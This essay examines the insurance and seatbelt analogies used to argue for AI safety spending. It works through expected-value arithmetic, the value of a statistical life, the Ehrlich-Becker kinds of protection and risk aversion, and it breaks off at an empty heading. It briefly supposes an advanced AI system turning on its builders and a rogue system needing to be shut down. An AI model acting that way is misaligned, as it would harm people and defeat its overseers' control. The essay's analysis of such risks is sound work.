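# Insurance and seatbelt analogies for paying the cost of AI safety

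## The argument and the two everyday precautions behind it

People who want more money spent on AI safety, or AI development slowed, often compare these precautions to insuring a house or wearing a seatbelt. Most houses never burn down and most drives end without a crash, yet hardly anyone thinks it foolish to buy insurance or buckle up. They argue that society should likewise accept some expense or delay to guard against a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, even if it will probably never happen. The worst such catastrophe would be existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

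Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the insurance comparison in an August 2025 podcast interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked him whether the big risk wasn't that bad regulation would slow AI down and deprive people of the benefits of 10% annual economic growth. Amodei answered that he had lost relatives to diseases that became curable a few years later, so he understood the harm slow progress does. But he said some of the dangers could threaten civilisation, and he thought the trade-off was modest: "we could have 9% economic growth and buy insurance against all of these risks."

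He wanted safety and security measures that slow the technology slightly or not at all, rather than a pause, a temporary stop to the development of more capable systems. He thought a pause was impossible, given rival countries and the trillions of dollars invested against it. He did not say how much of the danger his measures would remove. It is also not obvious that a percentage point of growth is a small loss, since growth compounds. To the forum user who circulated the exchange, ruling out a pause seemed to fit poorly with Anthropic's 2023 statement that it should act as if the most pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

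### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the reasoning behind Amodei's remark and others like it goes roughly as follows.

1. A catastrophe caused by AI is possible, and it would be terrible.
2. Some available precaution would make it less likely, or less bad.
3. That precaution is cheap beside the expected loss it removes.
4. So we should pay for it, and should not call the money wasted if nothing happens.

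A critic can reject any one of the first three premises without rejecting the others. For example, someone might grant a 1% chance of disaster within a decade and still refuse to pay for AI safety because they think nobody can make a system safe before knowing how it will work. They would be denying premise 2, and stressing how bad extinction would be doesn't answer that objection.

Premise 3 is the easiest to get wrong. The cost has to be small compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes, rather than with the whole loss. A measure that costs a tenth of the expected loss but removes only a hundredth of it costs ten times as much as it saves.

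The second half of premise 4 is about hindsight. A homeowner who reaches old age without a fire did not waste forty years of premiums, because she could not have known in any of those years that the house would survive. That seems right, but the same reasoning could defend any purchase, including a lucky charm against fire. For houses, we can learn which precautions work from records of other people's fires. If a catastrophe that can happen only once does not happen, that outcome alone would not show whether the precaution worked, there was never any danger, or we were lucky.

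### The decision rule

Premises 2 and 3 together amount to a piece of arithmetic. Let *p*₀ be the probability of the disaster without the precaution, *p*₁ the probability with it, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost. The rule is to pay when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*,

that is, when the fall in probability times the loss exceeds the cost. For a precaution that shrinks the loss and leaves its probability alone, the left-hand side becomes the probability times the fall in the loss. The cost *C* is the premium. In ordinary speech a premium is the yearly payment on a policy; in the AI case the word covers whatever a safety measure costs in money, growth or time.

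Dividing the cost by the loss gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the cost. Suppose rewiring a $300,000 house costs $600. The break-even reduction is 600 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 500, so the rewiring is worth the money if it lowers the chance of losing the house by at least that much. The calculation doesn't require knowing how likely a fire was before the rewiring, which makes it useful when the starting probability is disputed. Someone still has to judge whether the precaution would reduce the risk enough.

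Applying the rule to deaths requires a figure for *L*. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Despite its name, the figure does not measure what a particular person is worth, or what that person would pay to escape certain death.

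In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones converted the $10 million into years of consumption, a unit that suits questions about whole economies. He divided it by average consumption per person in the United States, which was about $56,000 in 2023, and found that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of average consumption.

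The person Jones has in mind is 40 years old, with about 40 years to live. Valuing that person's life at 180 years of consumption means that people value a year of being alive at about 4.5 times what they spend in it. This is less odd than it may look, because people can only benefit from spending while they are alive. The conversion lets us compare a risk of death directly with a share of income. Cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth 1.8 years of consumption, or $100,000, which is more than the country's yearly output per person (around $85,000, according to Jones). Giving up 1% of consumption for one year breaks even if it cuts the risk of death by 0.01 ÷ 180, or about 1 in 18,000. Giving up 1% for ten years requires a reduction of about 1 in 1,800, ignoring discounting.

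The figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and nobody with 40 years left to live could give up 180 years of consumption. The conversion is therefore reliable when the risk is a fraction of a percent, but becomes less reliable as the risk approaches 10% or 50%.

The argument doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. Jones's baseline gives future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also object to appealing to all the people who might one day live, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by the people alive now.

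The arithmetic also shows why someone can support AI safety without being a "doomer", a common name for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. World output is about $100 trillion a year. Suppose humanity's survival is worth only ten times that, $1 quadrillion. This is about $125,000 per person, far below the $10 million figure. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth $1 trillion. If the whole risk is one in a thousand, $1 trillion is the value of removing all of it, and a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $100 billion. Someone who puts the risk that low therefore still has reason to support spending a great deal on safety, but not the full $1 trillion, as people sometimes conclude, unless it would eliminate the risk.

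### How an insurer prices a house fire

An insurer uses its claims records to group houses by features associated with past fires, such as building materials, the age of the wiring and the distance to a fire station. It then calculates how often houses in each group have burned. That frequency is an actuarial probability, meaning one estimated from many similar past events.

Suppose the insurer covers 100,000 similar houses, 300 of them have a fire in a typical year, and the average claim is $100,000. Each house then has a 0.3% chance of a fire each year, and multiplying that by the $100,000 loss gives $300. This is the actuarially fair premium, the price at which the insurer would, on average, pay out exactly what it took in. The insurer must also cover its staff, reserves and profit, so it might charge $400.

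The insurer can check this price and the individual homeowner cannot, which matters for the comparison with AI. If fires strike houses independently, the number of fires will fall between 265 and 335 in about nineteen years out of twenty, so an insurer that sees 450 two years in a row knows its estimate is off. A homeowner could never learn this from her own house, which would burn about once in three centuries at the estimated rate.

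The other is that she pays more than the policy is worth on average, $400 a year for an expected $300 back, and the policy doesn't make a fire less likely. She should decline it under the decision rule if the loss is counted in dollars. She still buys it, sensibly, because losing $100,000 at once would hurt her far more than a thousand times as much as losing $100. Economists call this risk aversion, the preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. House insurance is therefore a less straightforward model for the AI argument than it first appears, because people's good reason for buying it isn't the one in premises 2 and 3.

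### What a seatbelt costs and what it does

The seatbelt fits the premises better. It makes death less likely in a crash, though it does not prevent the crash. According to *Seat Belts and Child Restraints*, a review by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a lap and shoulder belt lowers the risk of fatal injury to people in the front seats of a car by 45%, and the risk of moderate-to-critical injury by 50%. In light trucks the figures are 60% and 65%.

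Buckling up takes a "brief moment," according to NHTSA's public appeal *Seat Belts Save Lives*. The belt also costs money, but every new passenger car has had combined lap and shoulder belts since 1974, so a driver deciding whether to wear one has already paid for it.

We can apply the decision rule to these figures. NHTSA counts 26,325 vehicle occupants killed in 2021 whose belt use was known, and half were wearing a restraint. That is some 13,000 deaths among roughly 300 million Americans who buckle up, or about 44 per million. If the belt cuts the risk by 45%, the same people would have faced about 80 deaths per million without it. The belt therefore lowers each person's yearly risk of death by about 36 in a million, which is worth about $360 at $10 million per statistical life. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 trips a year, spends five seconds buckling up on each, and values time at $20 an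 hour. Buckling up then takes 83 minutes a year, worth about $28. This estimate is rough, but the benefit is more than ten times the cost, and no plausible change to the assumptions about time would reverse the result. The driver would break even if the belt lowered the yearly risk of death by only about 3 in a million.

Measuring how well seatbelts work takes some care, even with tens of thousands of deaths a year to study. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, reports that 91.2% of people wore belts in 2024 and that 48.4% of the occupants killed were unbelted. Taken at face value, those figures imply that an unbelted traveller is nearly ten times as likely to die as a belted one, whereas a 45% reduction in the risk of death implies a ratio of only about 1.8. Most of the gap is presumably due to differences in who goes without a belt and when. For example, observers count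 belt use by day, but NHTSA reports that people buckle up less at night. Of the occupants killed at night, 57% are unbelted, against 43% in the daytime. Crediting the belt with the whole tenfold difference would greatly overstate its effect, and that error can be detected only because there are so many crashes to compare.

### What the comparison lends to the AI case

Arguments for AI safety that appeal to seatbelts or house insurance rest on a good rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is that a precaution can be worth taking even when the harm is unlikely. People often make the mistake of concluding that we should spend nothing on a risk because it probably won't happen, an inference that anyone with house insurance already rejects.

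The comparison supplies no evidence that the AI danger is real. Drivers know that cars crash, and insurers know how many houses burn, but data on kitchen fires can't show whether an advanced AI system would turn on the people who built it. That probability has to be estimated from other evidence, and a critic who thinks it is practically zero can accept everything above about seatbelts and insurance and still see no reason to pay for AI safety. Familiar examples may hide the need for separate evidence, because a listener who pictures a car crash is picturing something that certainly happens, and may feel a little more certain about the AI danger as a result.

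The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has proposed a principle for cases where nobody has good numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was criticizing a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. He took no side on whether the doomsday was likely, but argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it as confidently as they would need to, given how much could be lost.

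Price supports the principle with cases where people already accept lopsided standards of proof. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. On AI, he argues, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the risk aside.

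Price turns to aerospace for a sense of how low the acceptable risk should be. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers had been aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation is much safer, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten our species.

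The principle is hard to dispute as a guide to what deserves attention, but it is much less useful as a guide to spending because it leaves out the cost of acting. Under the aviation benchmark, if we tolerate one serious accident in 10 million flights and each kills 150 people, then holding expected deaths constant for a population of eight billion would mean tolerating a risk of about 1 in 500 trillion. No engineer could show that any technology is that safe. Price therefore gives a reason to put AI risk on the agenda, but deciding what to spend still requires asking what a given precaution costs and how much risk it removes.

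Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves to be taken seriously because the impact could be so large. In a later essay from July 2024, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that it may be worth slowing down and finding the cure for cancer "a bit later". Amodei also had delays to medical cures in mind when he spoke of his relatives, but Bengio is more willing to accept them.

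### Seatbelts in the public debate

Prominent people often mention seatbelts when they discuss AI, but usually to support a different point. Bill Gates wrote in an essay, which Fortune (2023) covered that July, that societies had responded to the dangers of cars with rules rather than a ban. In a passage that the website OODA Loop reproduced, he called the present stage of AI "analogous to those uncertain times before speed limits and seat belts". He was mainly reassuring readers that people have brought dangerous machines under control before.

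By 2026 Gates was warier of such parallels. His essay of 26 August that year called for much more urgent preparation, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*. In a shortened reprint, *Guest essay*, Gates wrote that analogies to the effects of past innovations "are misleading", since no earlier technology spread so fast or could think and move like a human. He was explaining why people underestimate AI and wasn't criticizing the seatbelt analogy in particular. In the same essay, he also argued for accepting a small cost to protect jobs: a tax on robots and AI use would be somewhat inefficient, but a society made richer by AI could afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

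Elon Musk's seatbelt story is about car makers, who he said fought seatbelts for ten to twenty years after the data were clear. He told it on Joe Rogan's podcast while calling for an AI regulator modeled on the US aviation and drug agencies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He then somewhat weakened the example by suggesting that good airbags may have made belts unnecessary. In another interview, *Elon Musk: Regulation of AI Safety*, he added that a regulator is usually created only after something terrible has happened and the public has protested, and then takes years to act. A regulator created this way would come too late for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

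Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, used the same history in 2026. In the Pioneers of AI podcast *What it means to be raised by AI*, he said that car companies lobbied against seatbelts and that sales soared once the law required them. He gave no figures, and any rise in sales may have had other causes. Musk and Tegmark were both arguing that companies resist safety rules that would do them little harm. That may well be true, but it is a claim about industry lobbying and would hold whether the risk was small or large.

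The biologist Kevin Esvelt, on stage with Tegmark, came closer to the argument from small odds. He said he still wears a seatbelt in a self-driving taxi and would think it prudent even if such cars had made accidents rare. But in his version AI is the seatbelt, because he hopes it will help people spot dangers from other technologies, especially engineered viruses, before anyone can exploit them.

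Some of the people most worried about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reject the comparison. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that the book's case rests on a small chance of disaster. If AI were a car, they would be shouting that it is "careening toward a cliff", not asking the driver to pull over because of faulty seatbelts. In their view, talk of insurance premiums makes the danger sound far more remote than it is.

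Amodei's remark is thus the clearest example of the analogy being used in the sense of the four premises, but it relies on several assumptions that hold for seatbelts and may not hold for AI. A driver deciding whether to buckle up can look up the probability of dying in a crash and knows that wearing a belt is a tiny burden. Belts work, researchers have measured how well, and the person protected is the one wearing the belt. Belts also do no harm elsewhere, at least if people don't drive more recklessly when wearing them. A government or company paying for AI safety could not get the probability of a catastrophe from a record of past ones. It might have to give up a percentage point of growth or accept years of delay, and it would need a safety measure that works as its makers hope. Rivals who paid nothing would share the protection, and the government or company could not be sure that those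 rivals, or its own engineers, would go on behaving as before.

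## Buying a payout compared with preventing the loss

When Amodei spoke of giving up a point of growth to "buy insurance", he meant measures that would make a disaster less likely, not ones that would pay anyone compensation. A fire insurance policy pays the owner after a fire but leaves the house as likely to burn as before. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished these kinds of protection in a 1972 article, "Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection". Economists who built on it found that a good reason to buy insurance can be a bad reason to pay for preventing the loss.

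### Ehrlich and Becker's three kinds of protection

Ehrlich and Becker distinguished market insurance, a contract that pays money after a loss, from self-insurance and self-protection. Self-insurance is spending that makes a loss smaller, and self-protection is spending that makes it less likely.

Take a person with wealth *w* who has a probability *p* of losing an amount *L*, and who spends *C* on protection. Let *u* stand for utility, a number for how well off she is at a given level of wealth. Economists assume that she tries to maximise her expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. If she buys a policy that pays *I* after a loss, her expected utility is

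*p* × *u*(*w* − *C* − *L* + *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *C*).

The first term is the outcome with a fire and the second the outcome without one. If the policy covers the whole loss, *I* equals *L* and she ends up with the same wealth either way. With self-insurance nobody sends her money, but the loss shrinks as she spends more, so *L* becomes *L*(*C*):

*p* × *u*(*w* − *C* − *L*(*C*)) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *C*).

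With self-protection the loss keeps its size and the probability falls instead:

*p*(*C*) × *u*(*w* − *C* − *L*) + (1 − *p*(*C*)) × *u*(*w* − *C*).

Both sorts of insurance leave her poorer if there is no fire and richer if there is one, whereas self-protection leaves her poorer in both cases. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) quotes Ehrlich and Becker's remark that self-protection "does not redistribute income", because she pays the same amount whether or not there is a fire, and a fire still costs her the full *L*.

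Courbage, Rey and Treich's *Prevention and precaution* classes sprinklers and seatbelts as self-insurance, because they limit the damage from a fire or a crash. It classes locks and window bars as self-protection, because they make burglary less likely. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe. Driving slowly also does both, but it mainly makes a crash less likely.

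| | Houses | Roads | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market insurance | Fire policy | Car insurance | Liability cover |
| Self-insurance | Sprinklers | Seatbelts | Emergency response, backups |
| Self-protection | Safer wiring | Driving slowly | Alignment research, slowing development |

Whether a measure is self-insurance or self-protection depends on which event counts as the loss. A seatbelt is self-insurance if the loss is a crash, but self-protection if the loss is the driver's death. In the second case, the 45% reduction that NHTSA reports is a reduction in the probability of dying.

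### Sorting the AI measures

Liability cover pays the claims of people whom an AI system has harmed. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring whether to found an AI insurance company, planned to start by insuring software that does legal work, where a mistake can lead to a malpractice suit. They also hoped to make AI safer by charging careful customers less. Ehrlich and Becker had already shown that buying insurance may encourage self-protection rather than replace it if the premium falls when the customer takes more care. If the premium stays the same regardless of care, insurance gives the customer a reason to be less careful.

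Emergency response and backups are self-insurance. A hospital might be able to run for a week with its computers off, or a bank might keep copies of its records that no network can reach. These measures don't stop an AI system from attacking the hospital or the bank, and they are hard to test. Courbage and colleagues describe work by other economists in which more risk-averse people can sensibly spend less on self-insurance that may fail when needed, because their worst case is paying for a safeguard that doesn't work and still suffering the whole loss.

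Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, is self-protection if it succeeds. Slowing development is harder to classify. A driver who slows down is immediately safer, but a pause, or pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it), delays dangerous systems without making them safer. The probability of catastrophe falls only if somebody uses the extra time, for example to finish the alignment research. If hospitals use it to build backups, slowing down also makes the loss smaller. If nobody uses it, people alive in the meantime still benefit from the delay, but they don't get the protection that the driving comparison suggests.

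As with the seatbelt, whether a measure counts as self-insurance or self-protection depends on which loss we mean. A team that can shut down a rogue system provides self-insurance against losing control of AI and self-protection against extinction. Almost anything that helps against extinction is self-protection, because extinction can be made less likely but not smaller. Even a shelter that saved a few thousand people would count, since the disaster would then no longer be an extinction.

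Whole countries usually can't buy market insurance, so they have to choose between saving for a loss and making it less likely. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with 6-foot dikes and every 11 years with 15-foot dikes. The islanders can also store food for the floods. With 6-foot dikes, they must put aside 20 pounds in each of the five dry years to have 100 pounds ready. With 15-foot dikes, they have ten dry years and need to put aside only 10 pounds a year, so higher dikes reduce the amount they must save each year.

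A government can easily miss that saving if one ministry builds dikes and another stores food. Ihori and McGuire show that, when the country can store food at a fair price, such a government will build no dikes at all. Preventing a flood no longer seems worthwhile, because the stores cover the whole loss and nobody counts what they cost. That result won't carry over to a severe AI catastrophe, since no backup plan could cover the whole loss. But officials who judge emergency plans and alignment research separately will probably still tend to undervalue the research, because they leave out what it saves on emergencies.

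### What a payout requires

An insurer can promise a large sum for a small premium because it pools many risks. Flo and Rudolf give the example of a flood policy that costs £100 and has a 10% chance of paying out £600, so that the insurer expects to make £40. An insurer with ten such policies and no reserves takes in £1,000, and two claims bankrupt it. That happens about 26% of the time. With 100 policies it takes in £10,000 and can pay 16 claims, and the chance of 17 or more is only about 2%. (Flo and Rudolf put it at 0.2%, but that is the chance of 20 or more.)

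Pooling works only if losses don't hit most customers at the same time. If one flood hits everybody, an insurer with 100 policies is no better off than one with ten. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) states the condition more exactly: there must be a large group of potential insurers whose combined wealth is the same whether or not the losses occur.

An AI disaster could break this condition even if it killed only a small fraction of people. Suppose one killed 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people. At the US figure of $10 million per statistical life, the loss would be $800 trillion, about eight years of world output. That figure is too high for most countries, but even a tenth of it would make the loss equal to most of a year's output, and the people paying the claims would largely be the same people receiving the money.

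After human extinction, nobody would be left to claim on a policy, pay the claim or spend the money. Life insurance protects against "the economic impact of an untimely death", as Zeckhauser explains in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*. It pays the policyholder's surviving family, but extinction would leave no survivors. Literal insurance can therefore cover only AI disasters that people survive and that leave somebody solvent enough to pay.

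Cook and Graham's work on irreplaceable things suggests that paying to avoid extinction can make sense even if nobody can insure against it. They found that a sensible person offered insurance at a fair price on something money cannot replace, such as a family pet or a spouse's life, would usually buy less than full cover and might buy none. A household, they note, would insure each member for that person's net financial contribution plus funeral expenses, and for a dependent child that sum is negative. Parents can insure the house but not the children without loving the house more, because a payout would rebuild the house but do little to repair the loss of a child. They do better to spend the money while the child is alive, on a car seat for instance.

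Cook and Graham also proved that for most irreplaceable things, the amount of insurance a person would buy is less than what protection is worth to her. The same would apply to humanity's survival. The lack of a market in extinction insurance is no evidence about the value of preventing extinction.

Where a disaster is survivable but too big to insure, prevention may be worth more than the loss it avoids. Cook and Graham repeat Zeckhauser's example of a community that has no fire insurance and loses $10,000 to one fire each year. Renting a fire engine would prevent that fire but cost $12,000 a year. The community still gains by renting it, because without insurance the whole $10,000 loss falls on one household, and each household would rather pay a share of the engine's cost than risk bearing that loss alone. If the community could set up an insurance pool, the engine would be worth only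 $10,000 a year.

### Why a homeowner insures at a loss

The more risk-averse a homeowner is, the larger the average loss she will accept on an insurance policy. Suppose she has $400,000 in total, including a $300,000 house that has a 0.3% chance of being destroyed by fire each year. The actuarially fair annual premium is 0.003 × $300,000, or $900.

Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. This means that halving her wealth always hurts her equally, whether she falls from $400,000 to $200,000 or from $200,000 to $100,000. A fire would halve it twice. Without insurance her expected utility is

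0.997 × ln(400,000) + 0.003 × ln(100,000).

The certain sum that would leave the owner equally well off is $400,000 × (1/4)^0.003, or about $398,340. She would pay up to about $1,660 for full cover, $760 more than the fair premium. Someone who valued every dollar equally would pay no more than $900, so the extra $760 comes entirely from risk aversion. If the insurer charges $1,200 to cover its costs and profit, the owner loses $300 a year on average but is still right to buy.

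The amount the owner would pay above the fair premium almost disappears when the loss is small. If she has a 0.3% chance of losing a $3,000 laptop, the fair premium is $9.00 and the most she would pay is about $9.03. Any realistic mark-up would push the price above that, so she should go without the policy. Risk aversion makes insurance worth buying when a loss would change how much another dollar matters to her, and losing a laptop would barely change that.

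### Whether risk aversion also favours prevention

Suppose that instead of insurance the owner can buy safer wiring, which halves the chance of a fire to 0.15% for a year. This saves her $450 on average. With the same logarithmic utility, she would pay up to about $827 for it, so risk aversion raises the value of prevention here, as it did for insurance. It does not always do so.

In the working paper *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984), published as a journal article in 1985, Dionne and Eeckhoudt proved that a more risk-averse person always spends more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but may spend less on self-protection, which reduces its probability. This is because, as Ehrlich and Becker had noticed, an insurance policy improves the worst outcome, while money spent on prevention makes it worse. Someone who pays for safer wiring and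 has a fire anyway loses both the house and the price of the wiring.

Peter gives an example with large numbers. Somebody with $200 has a 65% chance of losing $100, and can pay $30 to cut that chance to 35%. The payment equals the average saving, so a person who values every dollar equally is indifferent. If she doesn't pay, she ends up with $100 or $200. If she pays, she ends up with $70 or $170, with a better chance of the higher amount. The average is $135 either way, and the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the outcomes are, is also the same. Paying replaces a likely but bearable loss with a less likely but worse one. A person with logarithmic utility refuses, and would pay at most about $27.40.

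*Risk and choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares self-protection to buying a raffle ticket. Both involve giving up money for certain in return for a better chance of a good result, and we wouldn't expect the most cautious people to buy the most tickets.

In Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example, which used a particularly simple utility curve, risk aversion increases spending on prevention when the chance of loss is below 50% and reduces it when the chance is above 50%. Gollier and colleagues explain this through the variance, which is greatest at even odds. Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% makes the future more predictable, but cutting it from 90% to 80% makes it less so, because a person who was nearly sure of the loss now has some hope of escaping it. With other utility curves the threshold may lie elsewhere, and Peter points out that it depends on the person's preferences, which makes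 the theory hard to test. Still, risk aversion favours prevention if the probability of loss is small enough.

For a survivable AI disaster, the result should rarely be a problem for people who make the usual insurance argument, because that argument is about disasters that will probably not happen. The result could matter to someone who thinks such a disaster is more likely than not, since they might reasonably want to keep some money for the aftermath.

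The timing of the payment also matters. In the examples so far, the money for prevention comes from the same funds that the loss would deplete. Society would pay for AI safety out of this year's income to guard against a catastrophe that might come years later. Gollier and colleagues report that in models with this timing, prevention resembles saving for future hardship, and the type of caution that made prevention less attractive in Peter's example makes it more attractive.

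### When the worst outcome is extinction

Dionne and Eeckhoudt's reason for spending less on prevention is that if the loss happens anyway, the person who paid is even worse off. After the fire, the owner of the badly wired house has $100,000 left, and each dollar matters four times as much to her as it did when she had $400,000. This reason doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to miss the money.

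Write *v* for the value of the outcome in which everyone is dead. The formula for self-protection becomes

*p*(*C*) × *v* + (1 − *p*(*C*)) × *u*(*w* − *C*).

The payment *C* has dropped out of the bad outcome, so it can't make that outcome worse. Economists use the same formula to value an individual's life. In the simplest case, where money is worth nothing to a person after death, the value of a statistical life is

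(*u*(*w*) − *v*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)),

where *u*′(*w*) is the utility of one more dollar while alive. Since the survival probability, 1 − *p*, is in the denominator, the value rises as death becomes more likely. At a 50% risk it is twice what it is when the risk is close to zero. Courbage and colleagues call this the "dead-anyway effect": money that you'll probably not live to spend is easy to part with. For individuals, a wish to leave something to their children weakens the effect. Humanity as a whole has no heirs.

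People feel the loss of money they give up before a catastrophe, although the dead-anyway effect assumes that the dead never feel the payment. If they give up 1% of their income for ten years and the catastrophe comes anyway, they will still have been 1% poorer for what might be the last ten years anyone has. But even if we count that sacrifice in full, it is the same whether or not the catastrophe follows, and it takes nothing from survivors in need, because extinction leaves none. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's objection therefore doesn't apply to extinction.

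That removes an objection, but it doesn't show that risk aversion gives us an extra reason to pay. A risk-averse homeowner would pay $760 above the fair premium, but risk aversion may not give a society reason to pay well above the expected loss to avoid extinction. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt studied this question for individuals in *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk*. They found that the answer depends on what else is held fixed, and that under many plausible assumptions risk aversion could either raise or lower what a person would pay to reduce their risk of death.

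Suppose dying were exactly as bad as losing all one's money. For a person with $400,000 who values every dollar equally, the formula puts the value of a statistical life at $400,000 when the risk is small. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, which makes her risk-averse, the value is $800,000. If it is the logarithm, as in the house example, the value is infinite, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. She should then be willing to pay nearly everything she owns to remove even the slightest risk of death, which nobody does.

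The mistake was to treat death as a very low bank balance. How somebody feels about losing $300,000 doesn't tell us how much she wants to be alive. If we set the value she puts on survival separately, extra risk aversion about money doesn't change what she would pay for a tiny reduction in risk, but it lowers what she would pay for a large reduction, because a big cut in income hurts her more.

The $10 million figure used in US policy is based on people's willingness to pay, so it already includes whatever caution they feel about dying. Adding a margin for risk aversion because homeowners pay one could count that caution twice.

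### The life-insurance exchange

These distinctions help with an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The opening post objected to treating a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 lives as equal to saving one life for certain. Both save one life on average, but the gamble wastes all the resources 999 times in 1,000. The post argued that averages are a reliable guide when a gamble is repeated many times, but that humanity faces extinction only once.

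A commenter replied with an analogy to life insurance. A healthy 30-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying (presumably in a given year), and the commenter asked whether it is irrational for that person to buy a cheap policy to protect their family.

The poster replied that an insurer isn't gambling, because it pools millions of policies and can predict how many customers will die, whereas humanity has no pool to join. The commenter correctly pointed out that the question had been about the customer, who can only die once. Pooling explains how the insurer can afford to sell the policy, but not why a person should want it. An owner can reduce the risk of fire by fitting safer wiring without joining any pool. Humanity's lack of a pool rules out a payout after extinction, but it isn't an objection to prevention.

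The poster then argued, more convincingly, that money loses value as it adds up, but lives don't. A person's last thousand dollars matter more than another thousand would to a millionaire, so it makes sense to give up a little of the less valuable money to protect the more valuable. The thousandth person saved matters as much as the first, so the reason for buying life insurance doesn't apply to deciding how many lives to save.

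This seems correct as a criticism of the analogy. The reason behind the homeowner's extra $760 doesn't apply to lives. But the criticism undermines the post it was meant to defend. If 1,000 lives matter exactly 1,000 times as much as one, then a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 is worth as much as saving one for certain, at least for anyone who weights outcomes by their probability. To prefer the certain rescue, one would have to think that each additional life counts for less, which the poster had just denied.

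People can also prefer certainty because they weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. *Willingness to pay, surplus and Insurance policy under dual theory* (Saidi, 2022) uses a theory in which people do this but value every dollar equally. Under this theory, a risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to remove a danger completely, but may pay less than the expected saving to reduce it partially.

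Suppose someone squares the probability of a good outcome before using it. They then value a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 doomed people at a thousandth of a life, so they strongly prefer the certain rescue. But suppose instead that 1,000 healthy people are in a building that has a 0.1% chance of collapsing and killing them all. Making it safe saves one life on average, and the same person values that at almost two. They also give nearly double weight to partial reductions while the danger is small, such as a cut from 1% to 0.9%. So someone who favours certainty in this way gives less weight to long shots at saving people who are almost sure to die, and more weight to reducing a danger that people will probably survive. People who compare AI safety to insurance usually have the second situation in mind.

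Another comment was that humanity may have many chances to reduce the risk, even though it can go extinct only once. If 1,000 independent projects each had a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The poster objected that this still compares one speculative estimate with another. That seems fair, and the projects probably wouldn't be independent. If current alignment methods stop working on systems much more capable than their developers, many projects could fail together.

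The life-insurance example shows that a small probability is not in itself a reason to refuse to pay. It doesn't show that prevention is worth its price, but the insurance comparison isn't needed for that. A homeowner who values every dollar equally would turn down the $1,200 policy, and every other policy priced to make a profit, but she would gladly pay $100 for a device that halves the risk of fire, because it saves her $450 on average. Expected value alone justifies the device, and it can justify AI safety measures in the same way, without any assumption about how risk-averse people are or should be.

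The case for prevention needs fewer assumptions than the case for house insurance in this respect, but it also depends on the precaution working. An insurance policy specifies in writing what the insurer will pay, and an owner who has badly misjudged the chance of a fire still gets her $300,000 if the house burns down. A precaution comes with no such guarantee. If the device doesn't work, or alignment research turns out not to make AI systems safer, the money has bought no protection.

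## Where the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from

A house insurer can work out the chance of a fire from its claims records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes because none has happened. People who quote a probability usually get it by asking AI researchers or people who have been good at predicting other things, or by multiplying together guesses at the probability of each step that would lead to disaster. Their estimates range from below 0.01% to 70%.

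### Asking AI researchers

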